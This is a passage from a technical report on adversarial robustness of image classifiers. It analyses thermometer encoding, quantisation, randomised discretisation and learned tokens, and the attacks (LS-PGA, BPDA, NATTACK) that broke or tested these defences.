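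Unlike one-hot codes, thermometer codes preserve the order of the levels, so similar shades have similar codes. The thermometer codes for 0.66 and 0.92 differ in three positions, and those for 0.13 and 0.92 differ in eight. Any two one-hot codes for different levels differ in two positions, so 0.92 is as far from 0.66 as it is from 0.13.

The encoding also affects training. A network given a one-hot code learns the weight for each level only from pixels at that level. In a thermometer code, the weight for the threshold at 0.3 affects the response to every brighter pixel, so training on an image with many light greys also changes how the network responds to white.

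The encoding makes the input k times larger. With 16 levels, the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image become 49,152 binary values. Only the first layer has to grow to match. A first layer with 16 filters of 3 × 3 pixels would have 6,912 weights instead of 432, a small addition to a network with millions of weights.

### What the first layer can learn

With an ordinary input, a pixel value x contributes w·x to a unit in the first layer, which is a straight line. With a thermometer code, it contributes

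h(x) = v₁τ(x)₁ + v₂τ(x)₂ + … + vₖτ(x)ₖ.

This sum is constant within a level and jumps by vⱼ at the threshold j/k, so the network can produce any step function with jumps at these thresholds. To give the response hⱼ to a value that has passed j thresholds, the unit uses the weights vⱼ = hⱼ − hⱼ₋₁ and the constant h₀.

Suppose a unit should respond only to medium greys between 0.4 and 0.6. With ten levels, it needs v₄ = +1 and v₆ = −1, with all other weights at zero. A pixel of 0.3 is below the fourth threshold and contributes 0. A pixel of 0.5 is above the fourth but below the sixth and contributes 1. A pixel of 0.9 is above both, so the two weights cancel and it contributes 0. A single weight on an ordinary pixel value cannot do this, although later layers of an ordinary network can.

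Buckman and colleagues hoped that thermometer encoding would break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. When a unit responds in steps, changing a pixel has no effect on it unless the pixel's value crosses a threshold.

The number of levels determines how often that happens. With 16 levels, each is 0.0625 wide. An attacker with a budget of 0.031 can move a pixel value within a range 0.062 wide, which touches at most two levels. If pixel values are evenly spread, about 93% can reach a neighbouring level. With 64 levels, each is 0.0156 wide, and a pixel value that isn't close to 0 or 1 can reach four or five levels.

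Thermometer encoding erases only the perturbations that rounding to the same levels would also erase. Two images have the same thermometer code exactly when each pixel falls in the same level in both, so an attacker can give the network as many distinct inputs as with rounding. Any robustness the encoding adds beyond rounding must come from the step functions that the network learns.

### When steps help and when they hurt

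The argument about averages for rounding also applies to these step functions. The following calculation was done for this report and is not a published result. It again assumes that pixel values are evenly spread and that the perturbation budget is small enough for each value to reach at most two levels.

At every threshold, crossing in one direction helps the attacker and crossing in the other does not. A pixel value lies within ε of the threshold on the side from which a crossing does harm with probability ε, and the crossing then changes the unit's input by |vⱼ|. The average harmful change per pixel value is therefore

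ε(|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |vₖ|),

or ε times the total amount by which the step function rises and falls.

A straight line from 0 to 1 has a total rise of 1, so the attacker gains ε on average. The average gain is the same for a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1 in 15 equal jumps, and for a single jump at 0.5. The medium-grey detector rises by 1 and falls by 1, which doubles the average gain. More flexible units can therefore be more vulnerable than linear ones, and the thermometer code does not limit the size of the jumps.

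The encoding can still help if the pixel values in the data have gaps. A network can set vⱼ to zero at every threshold near common pixel values and put its jumps where few pixels lie. On MNIST this amounts to learning two-level rounding. CIFAR-10 has no such gaps, so the encoding would have to help a network trained on photographs in some other way.

### An attack that searches over levels

Like rounding, a thermometer code has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so ordinary PGD fails against it. Buckman and colleagues therefore designed an attack specifically for their defence. The attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA), searches over the levels that each value can reach.

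Each level of each pixel value gets a score, called a logit. The attack turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses a number T, the temperature, to control how strongly the weights favour the highest score:

pⱼ = e^(uⱼ/T) / Σ e^(uₘ/T),

where uⱼ is the logit of level j and the sum runs over the reachable levels. The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. For every pixel value, find the levels within the budget and exclude all others.
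2. Draw a random starting logit for each reachable level from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Compute the weights and give the network the weighted average of the levels' codes.
4. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to each logit.
5. Move each logit by a fixed step in the direction of its slope's sign.
6. Lower the temperature, so that the average comes closer to a single code, and repeat from item 3.
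7. After the last step, choose the level with the highest logit for each value and test the resulting image on the real network.

If a pixel can reach the levels with codes 1111110000 and 1111111000, and the attack gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the network receives their weighted average, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.3, 0, 0, 0. No real pixel value has this code, but the network can still process it. The loss changes smoothly with the weights, so the attack can use the gradient to adjust them.

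This is a reasonable design, similar to the search over rounded images that He and colleagues had used against feature squeezing. It also made adversarial training possible. Buckman and colleagues generated the training images with seven steps of LS-PGA instead of the PGD steps that Mądry and colleagues had used.

### The claimed results

Buckman and colleagues' main reported result is an increase in accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack, from 93.20% to 94.30% on MNIST and from 50.00% to 79.16% on CIFAR-10. They also report that the encoding did not make the networks generalise worse. The 93.20% and 50.00% figures match those Mądry and colleagues had measured with PGD.

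The more detailed CIFAR-10 results at 0.031 include a network that Buckman and colleagues trained themselves without the encoding:

| Input | Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixel values | Adversarial | White-box, iterative | 41.78% |
| Thermometer code | Ordinary | One step | 48.50% |
| Thermometer code | Ordinary | LS-PGA | 50.50% |
| Thermometer code | Adversarial | Transfer | 67.96% |
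| Thermometer code | Adversarial | LS-PGA | 79.16% |

At face value, the encoding alone did better than adversarial training, without adding training time. Combining the two nearly doubled the robust accuracy of adversarial training alone, to 79.16%, which would be the highest on the current RobustBench list.

The apparent robustness was also limited to the perturbation budget used in training, 0.031. Beyond that budget, the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer network collapsed, though this does not contradict a claim of robustness at 0.031. The spacing of the thresholds may explain the collapse. With 16 levels, a change of 0.031 moves a pixel value past at most one threshold, while a change three times as large can move it past two. Training included no such jumps, so it did not constrain how the first layer responds to them.

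### Warning signs in the same table

Two comparisons in these results match the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues later listed. In one of them, on the ordinarily trained network, a single-step attack left 48.50% accuracy and the full iterative attack left 50.50%. The difference is small, but the iterative attack should have lowered accuracy much further than the single step did.

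The transfer result is harder to dismiss. Athalye and colleagues point out that perturbations made for a standard adversarially trained network, with no knowledge of the encoding, lowered accuracy by over 11 percentage points more than the white-box attack designed for the encoding.

Buckman and colleagues' own measurements showed that the robust accuracy of their best network was at most 67.96%, so the headline figure of 79.16% was too high. The bound might have been lower still if they had counted an image as fooled whenever either attack succeeded. Even so, 67.96% would have been far above any earlier result, so the table alone did not show that the defence had failed.

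### Why LS-PGA hardly moved

The step size is a likely explanation. With the settings in the paper, the CIFAR-10 attack takes seven steps of 0.01, starting from logits that typically differ by more than 1. The following estimate is again this report's own arithmetic and assumes that the program used these settings.

Suppose a pixel value can reach two levels, one of which is worse for the network. The two starting logits are independent, so their difference has a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. Half the time, the random start gives the harmful level the larger logit; otherwise, the attack has to reverse their order.

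At each step, the logit of the harmful level rises by 0.01 and the other falls by 0.01. Their difference changes by 0.02 per step and by 0.14 after seven. The attack therefore changes its chosen level only if the harmful one started less than 0.14 behind. This has a probability of

Φ(0.14/√2) − ½ ≈ 0.04,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For about 96% of the two-level pixels, the final choice is simply the random starting choice. Lowering the temperature makes no difference here, because it changes neither the order of the logits nor the signs of the slopes.

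Larger steps would have changed the result completely:

| Step size | Two-level pixels whose level changes | Pixels at the harmful level after seven steps | Shift relative to the best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4% | 54% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 34% | 84% | 68% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The last column is an estimate that treats the loss as linear in the pixel changes. Pixels at the harmful level raise the loss and those at the other level lower it, so an even split has no effect on average and a split of 54 to 46 has 8% of the full effect. On this estimate, LS-PGA with a nominal budget of 0.031 raised the loss about as much as a perfect attack with a budget of 0.0025, which is less than one 8-bit step. The rest of its perturbation was random noise, which does little harm.

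More steps could have made up for their small size, but correcting 95% of the wrongly chosen levels would have taken about 140 steps of 0.01. Buckman and colleagues tested larger steps only on MNIST.

The estimate assumes that every slope has the right sign, which favours the attack. It leaves out interactions between pixels in a deep network, so it cannot predict an accuracy. But it fits the observation that the iterative attack did no better than a single step.

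### The attack with a clipped ramp

Athalye and colleagues attacked thermometer encoding with BPDA, which runs the real code forwards and uses a smooth stand-in when computing the slopes. The identity is unsuitable as a stand-in here, because the code turns one number into k numbers. They used a ramp for each position instead:

τ̂(x)ⱼ = min(max(x − j/k, 0), 1).

The ramp is zero up to the threshold and then rises with the pixel value. Their paper says that rounding the ramp down gives the thermometer code, which must be a slip. For a pixel value of 0.66 and a threshold of 0.3, the ramp is 0.36, which rounds down to 0, but the code has a 1 at this position. Rounding up gives the correct value at every position. The slip doesn't affect the method, because the forward pass uses the real code and the backward pass uses only the slope of the ramp.

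That slope is 1 at every threshold the pixel has passed and 0 at the others. By the chain rule, the estimated slope of the loss with respect to the pixel is

∂L/∂x ≈ Σ ∂L/∂τⱼ, summed over the positions where τ(x)ⱼ = 1.

For the pixel value of 0.66, the attack adds up the slopes for the first six positions and takes a PGD step in the direction of the sum. If the sum is positive, it brightens the pixel, even though the encoding doesn't change until the value passes 0.7. With ten levels and a budget of 0.031, this pixel can't reach that threshold, but with 16 levels the next threshold is 0.6875, which it can reach.

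The estimate is crude because the sum leaves out the next threshold, which determines whether brightening the pixel does harm, and counts distant thresholds in full. Its direction will be right if the network's response mostly rises or mostly falls with brightness, but it can easily be wrong for a unit like the medium-grey detector. A closer approximation would use a short ramp around each threshold, so that only thresholds within the budget counted.

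The crude version was enough to break the encoding on its own. For a thermometer network with ordinary training, Athalye and colleagues report 50% accuracy under LS-PGA at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 1% at 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. They found no measurable improvement over a network without the encoding.

The attackers first reproduced the claimed result for the adversarially trained version, measuring 80% accuracy under LS-PGA. The same network was 30% accurate under BPDA. The reproduction rules out the objection that they had attacked a badly trained copy, because their copy did as well as the original on the original test. In slides for a conference talk, Carlini (2018) adds that the attackers had reproduced the original claims against the weaker attacks and had shown their results to the designers of the defences.

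Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy at the same budget, so adding the thermometer code had made the network less robust.

### A substitute that imitates the network

An attacker can also get round the missing slopes without a smooth stand-in for the code, by training a second network on ordinary pixel values to imitate the defended one and computing slopes through the second network. Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, used this method against the adversarially trained thermometer network that Athalye and colleagues had built. Their attacker does not know the weights or even that there is a defence, but can see the network's logits, its raw scores for the ten labels.

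They made eight copies of the CIFAR-10 test set and added random noise, with a larger maximum for each copy. For one substitute, the maximum rose from 2/255 to 16/255 in steps of 2/255, and for another from 5/255 to 40/255 in steps of 5/255. They recorded the defended network's scores for all the noisy images and trained the substitute to reproduce them, minimising the average squared difference

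(Z_target(x + r) − Z_substitute(x + r))²,

where Z stands for the scores and r for the noise.

The noise helps the substitute learn how the scores change around each image, including changes too small to alter the label. In a preliminary test on an undefended MNIST network, adding the noise reduced the average L2 size of the perturbation needed for the attack from 3.10 to 1.57, compared with 1.25 for a white-box attack.

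Against the thermometer network, Hashemi and colleagues searched for small L2 perturbations on the substitutes and checked every intermediate image on the real network. They used the first 100 test images that the network classified correctly:

| Substitutes used | Success rate | Average L2 size | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 96% to 99% | 3.45 to 3.54 | 51 seconds |
| Two | 99% | 2.96 to 3.14 | 56 to 58 seconds |
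| Four | 100% | 2.79 | 69 seconds |

These perturbations are too large to test the original claim. An L-infinity budget of 0.031 limits the L2 length to 1.72. The average length with four substitutes was 2.79, so at least some of the perturbations, and probably most, exceeded the budget. Hashemi and colleagues showed that an attacker can find adversarial examples even when the gradients are hidden, but they did not show how many exist within the budget.

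### A stronger attack without gradients

Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NATTACK*, kept to the budget of 0.031 and did more damage than BPDA. Their attack, after which the paper takes its name, uses only the network's outputs. It does not look for a single adversarial image directly but for a region of the ball where a randomly chosen image is likely to be one:

1. Choose a starting point close to the original image.
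2. Draw 300 random variations of it and clip each one to the ball.
3. Run the defended network on all of them and record the lead of the correct label over the next best.
4. Subtract the average lead from each result and divide by the standard deviation.
5. Move the point towards the variations with a small lead and away from those with a large one.
6. Repeat up to 600 times, then draw images around the final point until one fools the network.

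Averaging the loss over random variations of the input suits a network with steps, because the average has a useful slope even where the loss itself is flat. For example, pixel values of 0.66 and 0.67 give the same code and therefore the same loss. But if the attack draws random values around 0.66, some will pass the next threshold at 0.6875, and their share grows smoothly as the centre moves up, so the average loss changes smoothly too.

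The variations must also be large enough to reach the threshold. With the settings that Li and colleagues used, the random change to a medium-grey pixel has a standard deviation of about 0.05 before clipping, which exceeds the budget. Clipping therefore moves more than half of the variations to one end or the other of the pixel's permitted range.

The table compares success rates on CIFAR-10 at 0.031, counting only images that the network classified correctly before the attack. ZOO and QL are two older attacks that estimate gradients from the network's outputs. The last column is the accuracy that remains after NATTACK, calculated from the other figures.

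| Network | Clean accuracy | ZOO | QL | BPDA | NATTACK | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.0% | 99.3% | 96.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Thermometer, ordinary training | 92.8% | 0.0% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Thermometer, adversarial training | 88.5% | 0.0% | 42.3% | 76.1% | 91.2% | about 8% |
| Adversarial training alone | 87.3% | 16.9% | 40.3% | 46.9% | 47.9% | about 45% |

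ZOO makes a tiny change to one value at a time and measures the effect. It almost always succeeds against the undefended network and never against either thermometer network, because a tiny change rarely crosses a threshold. Someone who tested the defence with ZOO alone would have concluded that it was perfect.

Athalye and colleagues measured 30% accuracy for the combination of thermometer encoding and adversarial training, but this was evidently only an upper bound on its robustness. When Li and colleagues ran BPDA, accuracy fell to about 21%, and with NATTACK it fell to 8%. The two attacks were almost equally successful against adversarial training alone, which suggests that the crude slopes of the ramp weakened BPDA somewhat against the encoding.

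An experiment with QL shows how much the details of a gradient-free attack matter here. QL, which follows an estimated gradient and then returns the image to the ball, succeeded on 42.3% of the images against the adversarially trained thermometer network. When Li and colleagues clipped the variations before measuring the loss, the success rate rose to 54.7%. Writing the pixel values in a form that automatically keeps them between 0 and 1 raised it to 83.3%, and standardising the results, as in item 4, raised it to 90.9%, nearly matching the full attack's 91.2%.

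Transfer tests would have missed much of this weakness. Perturbations made for an undefended network with the same architecture rarely fooled the adversarially trained thermometer network, and those made for the thermometer network rarely fooled other defended networks. Li and colleagues attribute these low transfer rates to the thermometer network's unusual combination of two defences. So low transfer rates can simply mean that two networks make different mistakes.

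The claim that the encoding does not reduce accuracy on clean images also needs qualifying. With ordinary training, the copy of the thermometer network was 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the undefended network. With adversarial training, the thermometer network was 1.2 points more accurate than the network without the encoding, but this comparison is not very informative because the thermometer network was trained against a much weaker attack.

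### Would stronger training rescue the encoding?

These experiments do not show why the combination performed poorly. The thermometer code may itself make robust training harder, or the network may have been trained against too weak an attack. Athalye and colleagues favour the second explanation, in which the network saw only perturbations from the comparatively weak LS-PGA during training and could not adapt to a stronger attack.

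The estimate of the step size supports them. If 96% of the choices between two levels were random, the network mostly learned to tolerate random changes of level. Training on random noise had given Goodfellow and colleagues' networks almost no protection. The thermometer network did better, with 30% accuracy under BPDA compared with 0% after ordinary training, perhaps because even a slight bias towards harmful changes helps in training.

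The obvious remedy is to generate the training images with BPDA. It is reasonable to expect an improvement, because a thermometer network can do everything that a network with rounded inputs can. If all the weights for one pixel's thresholds are equal, the step function rises in equal steps, and the pixel contributes to the first layer just as a rounded pixel would. A perfect training method would therefore make the thermometer network at least as robust as a network of the same design whose inputs are rounded to the same levels.

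For photographs, that guarantee is modest, because rounding to 16 levels raised the robust accuracy of Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network only slightly, to about 47%. A thermometer network trained against BPDA might well reach a similar figure. That would recover most of the accuracy lost by training against a weak attack, but it would still be far below the claimed 79.16%.

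To do clearly better than rounding, the network would have to use jumps of different sizes at different thresholds, which rounding does not allow. The calculation of the average harm shows that training would need to find step functions that rise and fall little in total and jump where few pixel values lie, but CIFAR-10 has few such places.

A network trained against BPDA would also need to be tested with a different attack. It can learn to resist only attacks that use the ramp's slopes, just as networks trained on FGSM examples learned to resist only FGSM. NATTACK does not use those slopes, and it had already found adversarial examples that BPDA missed on the earlier thermometer network. A robust accuracy near that of ordinary adversarial training would be credible only if it also held up against such an attack.

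## Quantised networks, random rounding and learned image tokens

Rounding and thermometer encoding make pixel values discrete by a fixed rule before the network receives them. Researchers have also made the numbers inside the network discrete, rounded pixel values after adding random noise, and used a trained encoder to replace image patches with entries from a list. An L-infinity perturbation has a different effect in each case.

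### Rounding inside the network

Engineers often store a network's weights and activations (the outputs of its layers) in fewer bits to save memory and computation. Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found that rounding activations made a network less robust, although one might expect it to remove small changes at every layer, as rounding pixels can at the input. When they rounded the activations of a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 to five bits, clean accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.7%, but accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 fell from 39.3% to 30.2%.

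To find out why, they compared the first layer's activations for a clean image, A, with those for its perturbed copy, A′:

D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂.

Rounding the activations to three bits reduced this distance at small ε but increased it once ε exceeded about 3/255. Later layers enlarge the distance, so even a small initial perturbation can push activations across rounding boundaries deeper in the network.

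The arithmetic used for pixels helps explain the increase. If activations are evenly spread, a push of t moves only a share t/Δ of them, each by the full gap Δ. The average movement is still t, but the average squared movement grows from t² to

(t/Δ) × Δ² = tΔ.

If t is a tenth of the gap, the L2 distance becomes about three times as large. Real activations are not evenly spread, and many are exactly 0, which is half a gap from the nearest boundary. This may be why rounding still helped at small budgets.

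Rounding the weights causes an error even on clean images. If it changes a layer's weight matrix by ΔW, the layer's output for an input z shifts by ΔW·z, whose length is at most ‖ΔW‖ · ‖z‖. *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (2021) uses ‖ΔW‖ to estimate the damage from rounding in each layer. This measure depends only on the weights, so it needs no test images.

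### A penalty on amplification

Lin and colleagues tried to keep the perturbation small as it passed through the network. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so ten layers with a constant of 1.2 can enlarge a difference about sixfold. If every layer has a constant of 1, the difference cannot grow.

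For a linear layer and L2 distances, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix W. Computing it at every training step would take too long, so Lin and colleagues added a penalty that pulls all the singular values towards 1:

loss = cross-entropy + (β/2) Σ ‖WₗᵀWₗ − I‖².

The sum runs over the layers, I is the identity matrix, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.001, accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 no longer depended much on the number of bits:

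| Activation bits | No penalty: clean | No penalty: FGSM | Penalty: clean | Penalty: FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |

The penalty does not guarantee robustness, because rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. Two activations can be arbitrarily close together on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and still be rounded to values a full quantisation step apart. The penalty can only make perturbations less likely to push activations across a boundary.

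Most of the apparent robustness disappeared under PGD. Lin and colleagues computed gradients with the straight-through estimator (BPDA with the identity), so the attack accounted for the rounding. The penalised networks in the next table had one-bit activations, and the perturbations in the last column came from a separately trained network.

| Training | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | Transferred PGD, 8/255 |
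|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56% | 1% | 0% | 64% |
| Ordinary, penalty and rounding | 62% | 4% | 0% | 50% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 76% | 44% | 20% | 83% |
| Adversarial (PGD), penalty and rounding | 81% | 50% | 22% | 86% |

Without adversarial training, the defence kept only 4% accuracy at the usual perturbation budget. Lin and colleagues write that it consistently improves robustness to transferred perturbations, but in their own results for ordinary training, accuracy against these perturbations falls from 64% to 50%.

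The six-point gain with adversarial training may be real, but the attack took only ten steps at 8/255, and BPDA often needs more. Rounding alone probably contributes little to the gain. In another of their experiments, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had 50.51% accuracy under PGD at full precision and 48.90% with two-bit activations and no penalty.

The same experiment included an earlier defence that passes activations through a smooth S-shaped function (tanh) before rounding. It scored 71.03% under white-box PGD but only 61.57% under transferred perturbations, a sign of gradient masking.

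### Are quantised networks more robust at the same budget?

A newer study, *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025), seems to contradict the finding that quantised networks are more vulnerable. It tested quantised networks against attacks using 20 steps of PGD. Some had been trained with rounding in place, which lets the weights adapt to it, and others were rounded only after training.

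| Training | Rounding | Clean | ε = 0.015 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 79.28% | 8.02% | 3.21% |
| Ordinary | During training | 74.92% | 58.63% | 52.64% |
| Ordinary | After training | 71.77% | 15.53% | 8.32% |
| Adversarial | None | 78.25% | 75.30% | 74.53% |
| Adversarial | During training | 71.83% | 69.27% | 68.60% |
| Adversarial | After training | 65.29% | 63.46% | 62.85% |

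The attack was almost certainly too weak to show that rounding during ordinary training raises robust accuracy from 3% to 53%, as the reported figures suggest. At a perturbation size of 0.03, or about 7.7/255, it lowered the accuracy of the adversarially trained network without rounding by less than four percentage points. That network's accuracy under attack, 74.53%, would exceed the best RobustBench results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and for ImageNet at 4/255, although its clean accuracy is far lower than that of the top CIFAR-10 model.

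Guesmi and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness of low-precision networks to distorted gradients and numerical instability, which amounts to gradient masking. In their ImageNet tests, two-bit and four-bit networks lost accuracy more steeply than full-precision ones as the perturbation budget ε grew. Neither this study nor the one by Lin and colleagues gives good evidence that low precision alone protects a network at a fixed ε.

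Guesmi and colleagues mainly study a different threat, adversarial patches. A patch can change a small area of the image by any amount, so it lies far outside the usual L-infinity ball. On CIFAR-10 they used patches of 6 × 6 pixels, about 3.5% of the image. Patches computed on a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled a full-precision ResNet-56 84.17% of the time and a two-bit version 75.21% of the time. The success rate of another type of patch fell further, from 95.71% to 48.90%, on a VGG-16 at the lowest precision. Their defence trains on patches at varying precision and is designed for these attacks, not for small changes to every pixel.

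### Adding noise before rounding

An attacker who knows a fixed rounding boundary can push pixel values just across it. Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*, made the outcome of rounding uncertain. For ImageNet, their defence works as follows:

1. Draw 100 pixels at random from the image and add noise to their colours.
2. Choose five of these colours that are far apart as the codebook for this image.
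3. Add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 32 on the 8-bit scale to every colour value of the image.
4. Replace each noisy pixel with the nearest codeword and classify the result with an ordinary network.

In a greyscale example with codewords at 100 and 200, the boundary is at 150. Without noise, changing a pixel from 149 to 157 always switches its codeword from 100 to 200. With noise, the same change raises the probability of receiving 200 only from 49% to 59%. But noise also means that changes which would otherwise have no effect can now alter the codeword. A pixel at 110 or 118 would always become 100 without noise, but with noise, moving from 110 to 118 raises its probability of becoming 200 from 11% to 16%.

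If pixel values are evenly spread, the perturbation still moves them by ε on average in the harmful direction, but the noise makes this shift harder to distinguish from random variation.

Zhang and Liang turned this idea into an L-infinity certificate. Let m be the probability of the correct label minus that of the most likely wrong one, after noise and rounding. Let K be an upper bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the processed original and the processed attacked image. The attack can reduce m by at most √(2K), so the correct label stays the most likely one if

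K < m²/2.

For noise without rounding, K = nε²/(2σ²), where n is the number of pixel values and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Even if the classifier is always right on the noisy original (m = 1), the guarantee requires

ε < σ/√n.

An image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so with σ = 32 the limit is 0.062 on the 8-bit scale. Rounding reduces K to about a third, which raises the limit to roughly 0.11. This agrees with the plotted results of Zhang and Liang, whose ImageNet certificates are useful only below about 0.1. This distance is a tenth of one 8-bit step, so no other 8-bit image is that close to the original.

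On MNIST, the certificate covers meaningful budgets, especially if the defence first shrinks the image to fewer pixels. With shrinking, certified accuracy was higher than the undefended network's accuracy under attack at every budget tested. Without shrinking, the defence kept 94.4% accuracy under white-box PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 12.0% for the undefended network. Chen and colleagues had certified 96.43% accuracy at this budget with a fixed codebook and no noise.

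For photographs, the evidence for the claim therefore comes from attacks. Zhang and Liang replaced the rounding with a smooth weighted average of the codewords and averaged 100 random gradients at each of ten PGD steps, combining the ideas behind BPDA and EOT. They tested 1,000 ImageNet pictures from a competition that had already removed images networks often misclassify.

| Defence | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
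|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to four levels | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise and rounding to five colours | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Rounding did little alone, but adding it to noise clearly helped at the two larger perturbation budgets. The codebook also had to fit the image. In the smooth version of the defence, replacing the codebook with eight fixed colours reduced accuracy at 4/255 from 30.5% to 15.9%.

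This is better evidence than most early defences had, because the designers used an attack adapted to both the noise and the rounding. But their ten-step attack left even the undefended network with some accuracy at 4/255, a perturbation size at which AutoAttack reduces an ordinary ImageNet network to zero accuracy. A stronger attack might lower the other figures too.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) also combined BPDA and EOT, to attack a defence that adds noise before reducing the bit depth. On 100 ImageNet images, confident adversarial examples against defences without randomness needed an L2 distortion of less than 0.02 on the paper's scale. The attack still worked against the randomised defence, but it needed a distortion of more than 0.025 or 0.035, depending on the defence's settings.

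### An exact certificate from random thresholds

Random rounding can also give a proof of robustness to changes that an image file can store, though for the L_1 norm rather than L-infinity. In *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, Levine and Feizi (2021) developed a form of randomised smoothing, in which a network classifies many altered copies of an image and the most common label is chosen.

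Their method gives each pixel value a threshold s, drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 2λ, where λ is at least 0.5. If s is below 1, it splits the pixel range of 0 to 1 in two, and the network receives the midpoint of the part that contains the pixel's value. With a threshold of 0.4, for example, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a value of 0.9 becomes 0.7. If s is 1 or more, the network receives 0.5 whatever the pixel's value.

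Changing a pixel value by δᵢ affects what the network receives only if the threshold lies between the old and the new value, which has probability |δᵢ|/(2λ). The probability that anything in the image changes is therefore at most

(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|) / (2λ) = ‖δ‖₁/(2λ).

No label's share of the votes can change by more than this. If the winning label leads by d, the prediction is safe for every perturbation with

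‖δ‖₁ < λd.

The earlier calculation for fixed rounding assumed that pixel values were evenly spread. Here the defender spreads the thresholds evenly instead, so the result holds for every image and network.

Most smoothing methods test a random sample of copies, so their certificates have a small chance of being wrong. Levine and Feizi remove that chance by testing every case, which is possible because an 8-bit image has only 256 levels. A threshold's effect depends only on which two levels it lies between, so there are just 2λ × 255 positions to try. The proof allows the thresholds of different pixels to depend on each other, so they give each pixel a fixed offset and move all the thresholds together, wrapping round at the end of the range. At their strongest setting, λ is about 6.06, and roughly 3,090 copies cover every case. This took 0.41 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 13.44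 seconds for an earlier method that samples 100,000 copies.

At an L1 radius of 4.0, they certified 36.46% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 27.12% for the earlier method. The classifier's clean accuracy was 54.96%. At a radius of 0.5, they certified 72.25% with another setting, which had a clean accuracy of 81.50%. The certified percentages hold against any attack that produces an 8-bit image within the radius.

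An L1 radius of 4.0 lets an attacker turn four values from black to white, or change 127 values by 8/255. It does not cover the usual L-infinity attack, which changes all 3,072 values and can reach an L1 size of

3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 96.4.

Covering this would require λ to exceed 96.4 even with a unanimous vote. Only about one threshold in 193 would then fall inside the pixel range, so each copy would contain information about only about 16 of the 3,072 values. Levine and Feizi left open whether similar methods could work for other norms.

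### Learned tokens instead of rounded pixels

Some image models use a learned codebook for patches instead of a list of allowed pixel values. An encoder network turns the image into vectors h₁, …, h_T, called embeddings, and replaces each with the nearest of K learned vectors e₁, …, e_K:

qᵢ = the k for which ‖hᵢ − eₖ‖₂ is smallest.

The number qᵢ is a discrete token. An image model can read the sequence of tokens much as a language model reads text.

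Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, argued that such tokens do not change under small perturbations and make a model rely more on shape. They trained vision transformers on tokens alone and on tokens combined with pixels. The table gives results for their ViT-B, a medium-sized transformer. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that classifiers often get wrong.

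| Input | ImageNet | Artistic renditions | Sketches | Stylised images | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 78.73% | 38.15% | 28.60% | 10.39% | 16.92% |
| Tokens | 78.67% | 48.82% | 39.10% | 22.19% | 14.77% |
| Both | 79.48% | 44.77% | 34.59% | 19.38% | 17.20% |

The gains on drawings and stylised images are large and seem to depend on discretisation. When Mao and colleagues added continuous features from a similar encoder instead of tokens, robustness did not improve. The tokens did worse on ImageNet-A, probably because they often lose small objects. They also preserve text and human faces poorly.

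These tests measure robustness to changes in style or image quality. None of the seven benchmarks contains perturbations computed against the model under test, so good scores are weak evidence of robustness within the L-infinity ball. An attacker could also perturb the combined model's ordinary pixel input and leave the tokens unchanged.

### How a small pixel change switches a token

The nearest-vector rule divides the space of embeddings into cells, one for each token. The boundary between two cells lies halfway between their codebook vectors, as it does between two pixel levels. The distance from an embedding h in the cell of e₁ to the boundary with e₂ is

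(‖h − e₂‖² − ‖h − e₁‖²) / (2‖e₁ − e₂‖).

For codebook vectors e₁ = (0, 0) and e₂ = (1, 0), the embedding h = (0.45, 0.2) is (0.3425 − 0.2425)/2 = 0.05 from the boundary between the two tokens. Moving the embedding slightly more than 0.05 to the right changes its token from e₁ to e₂.

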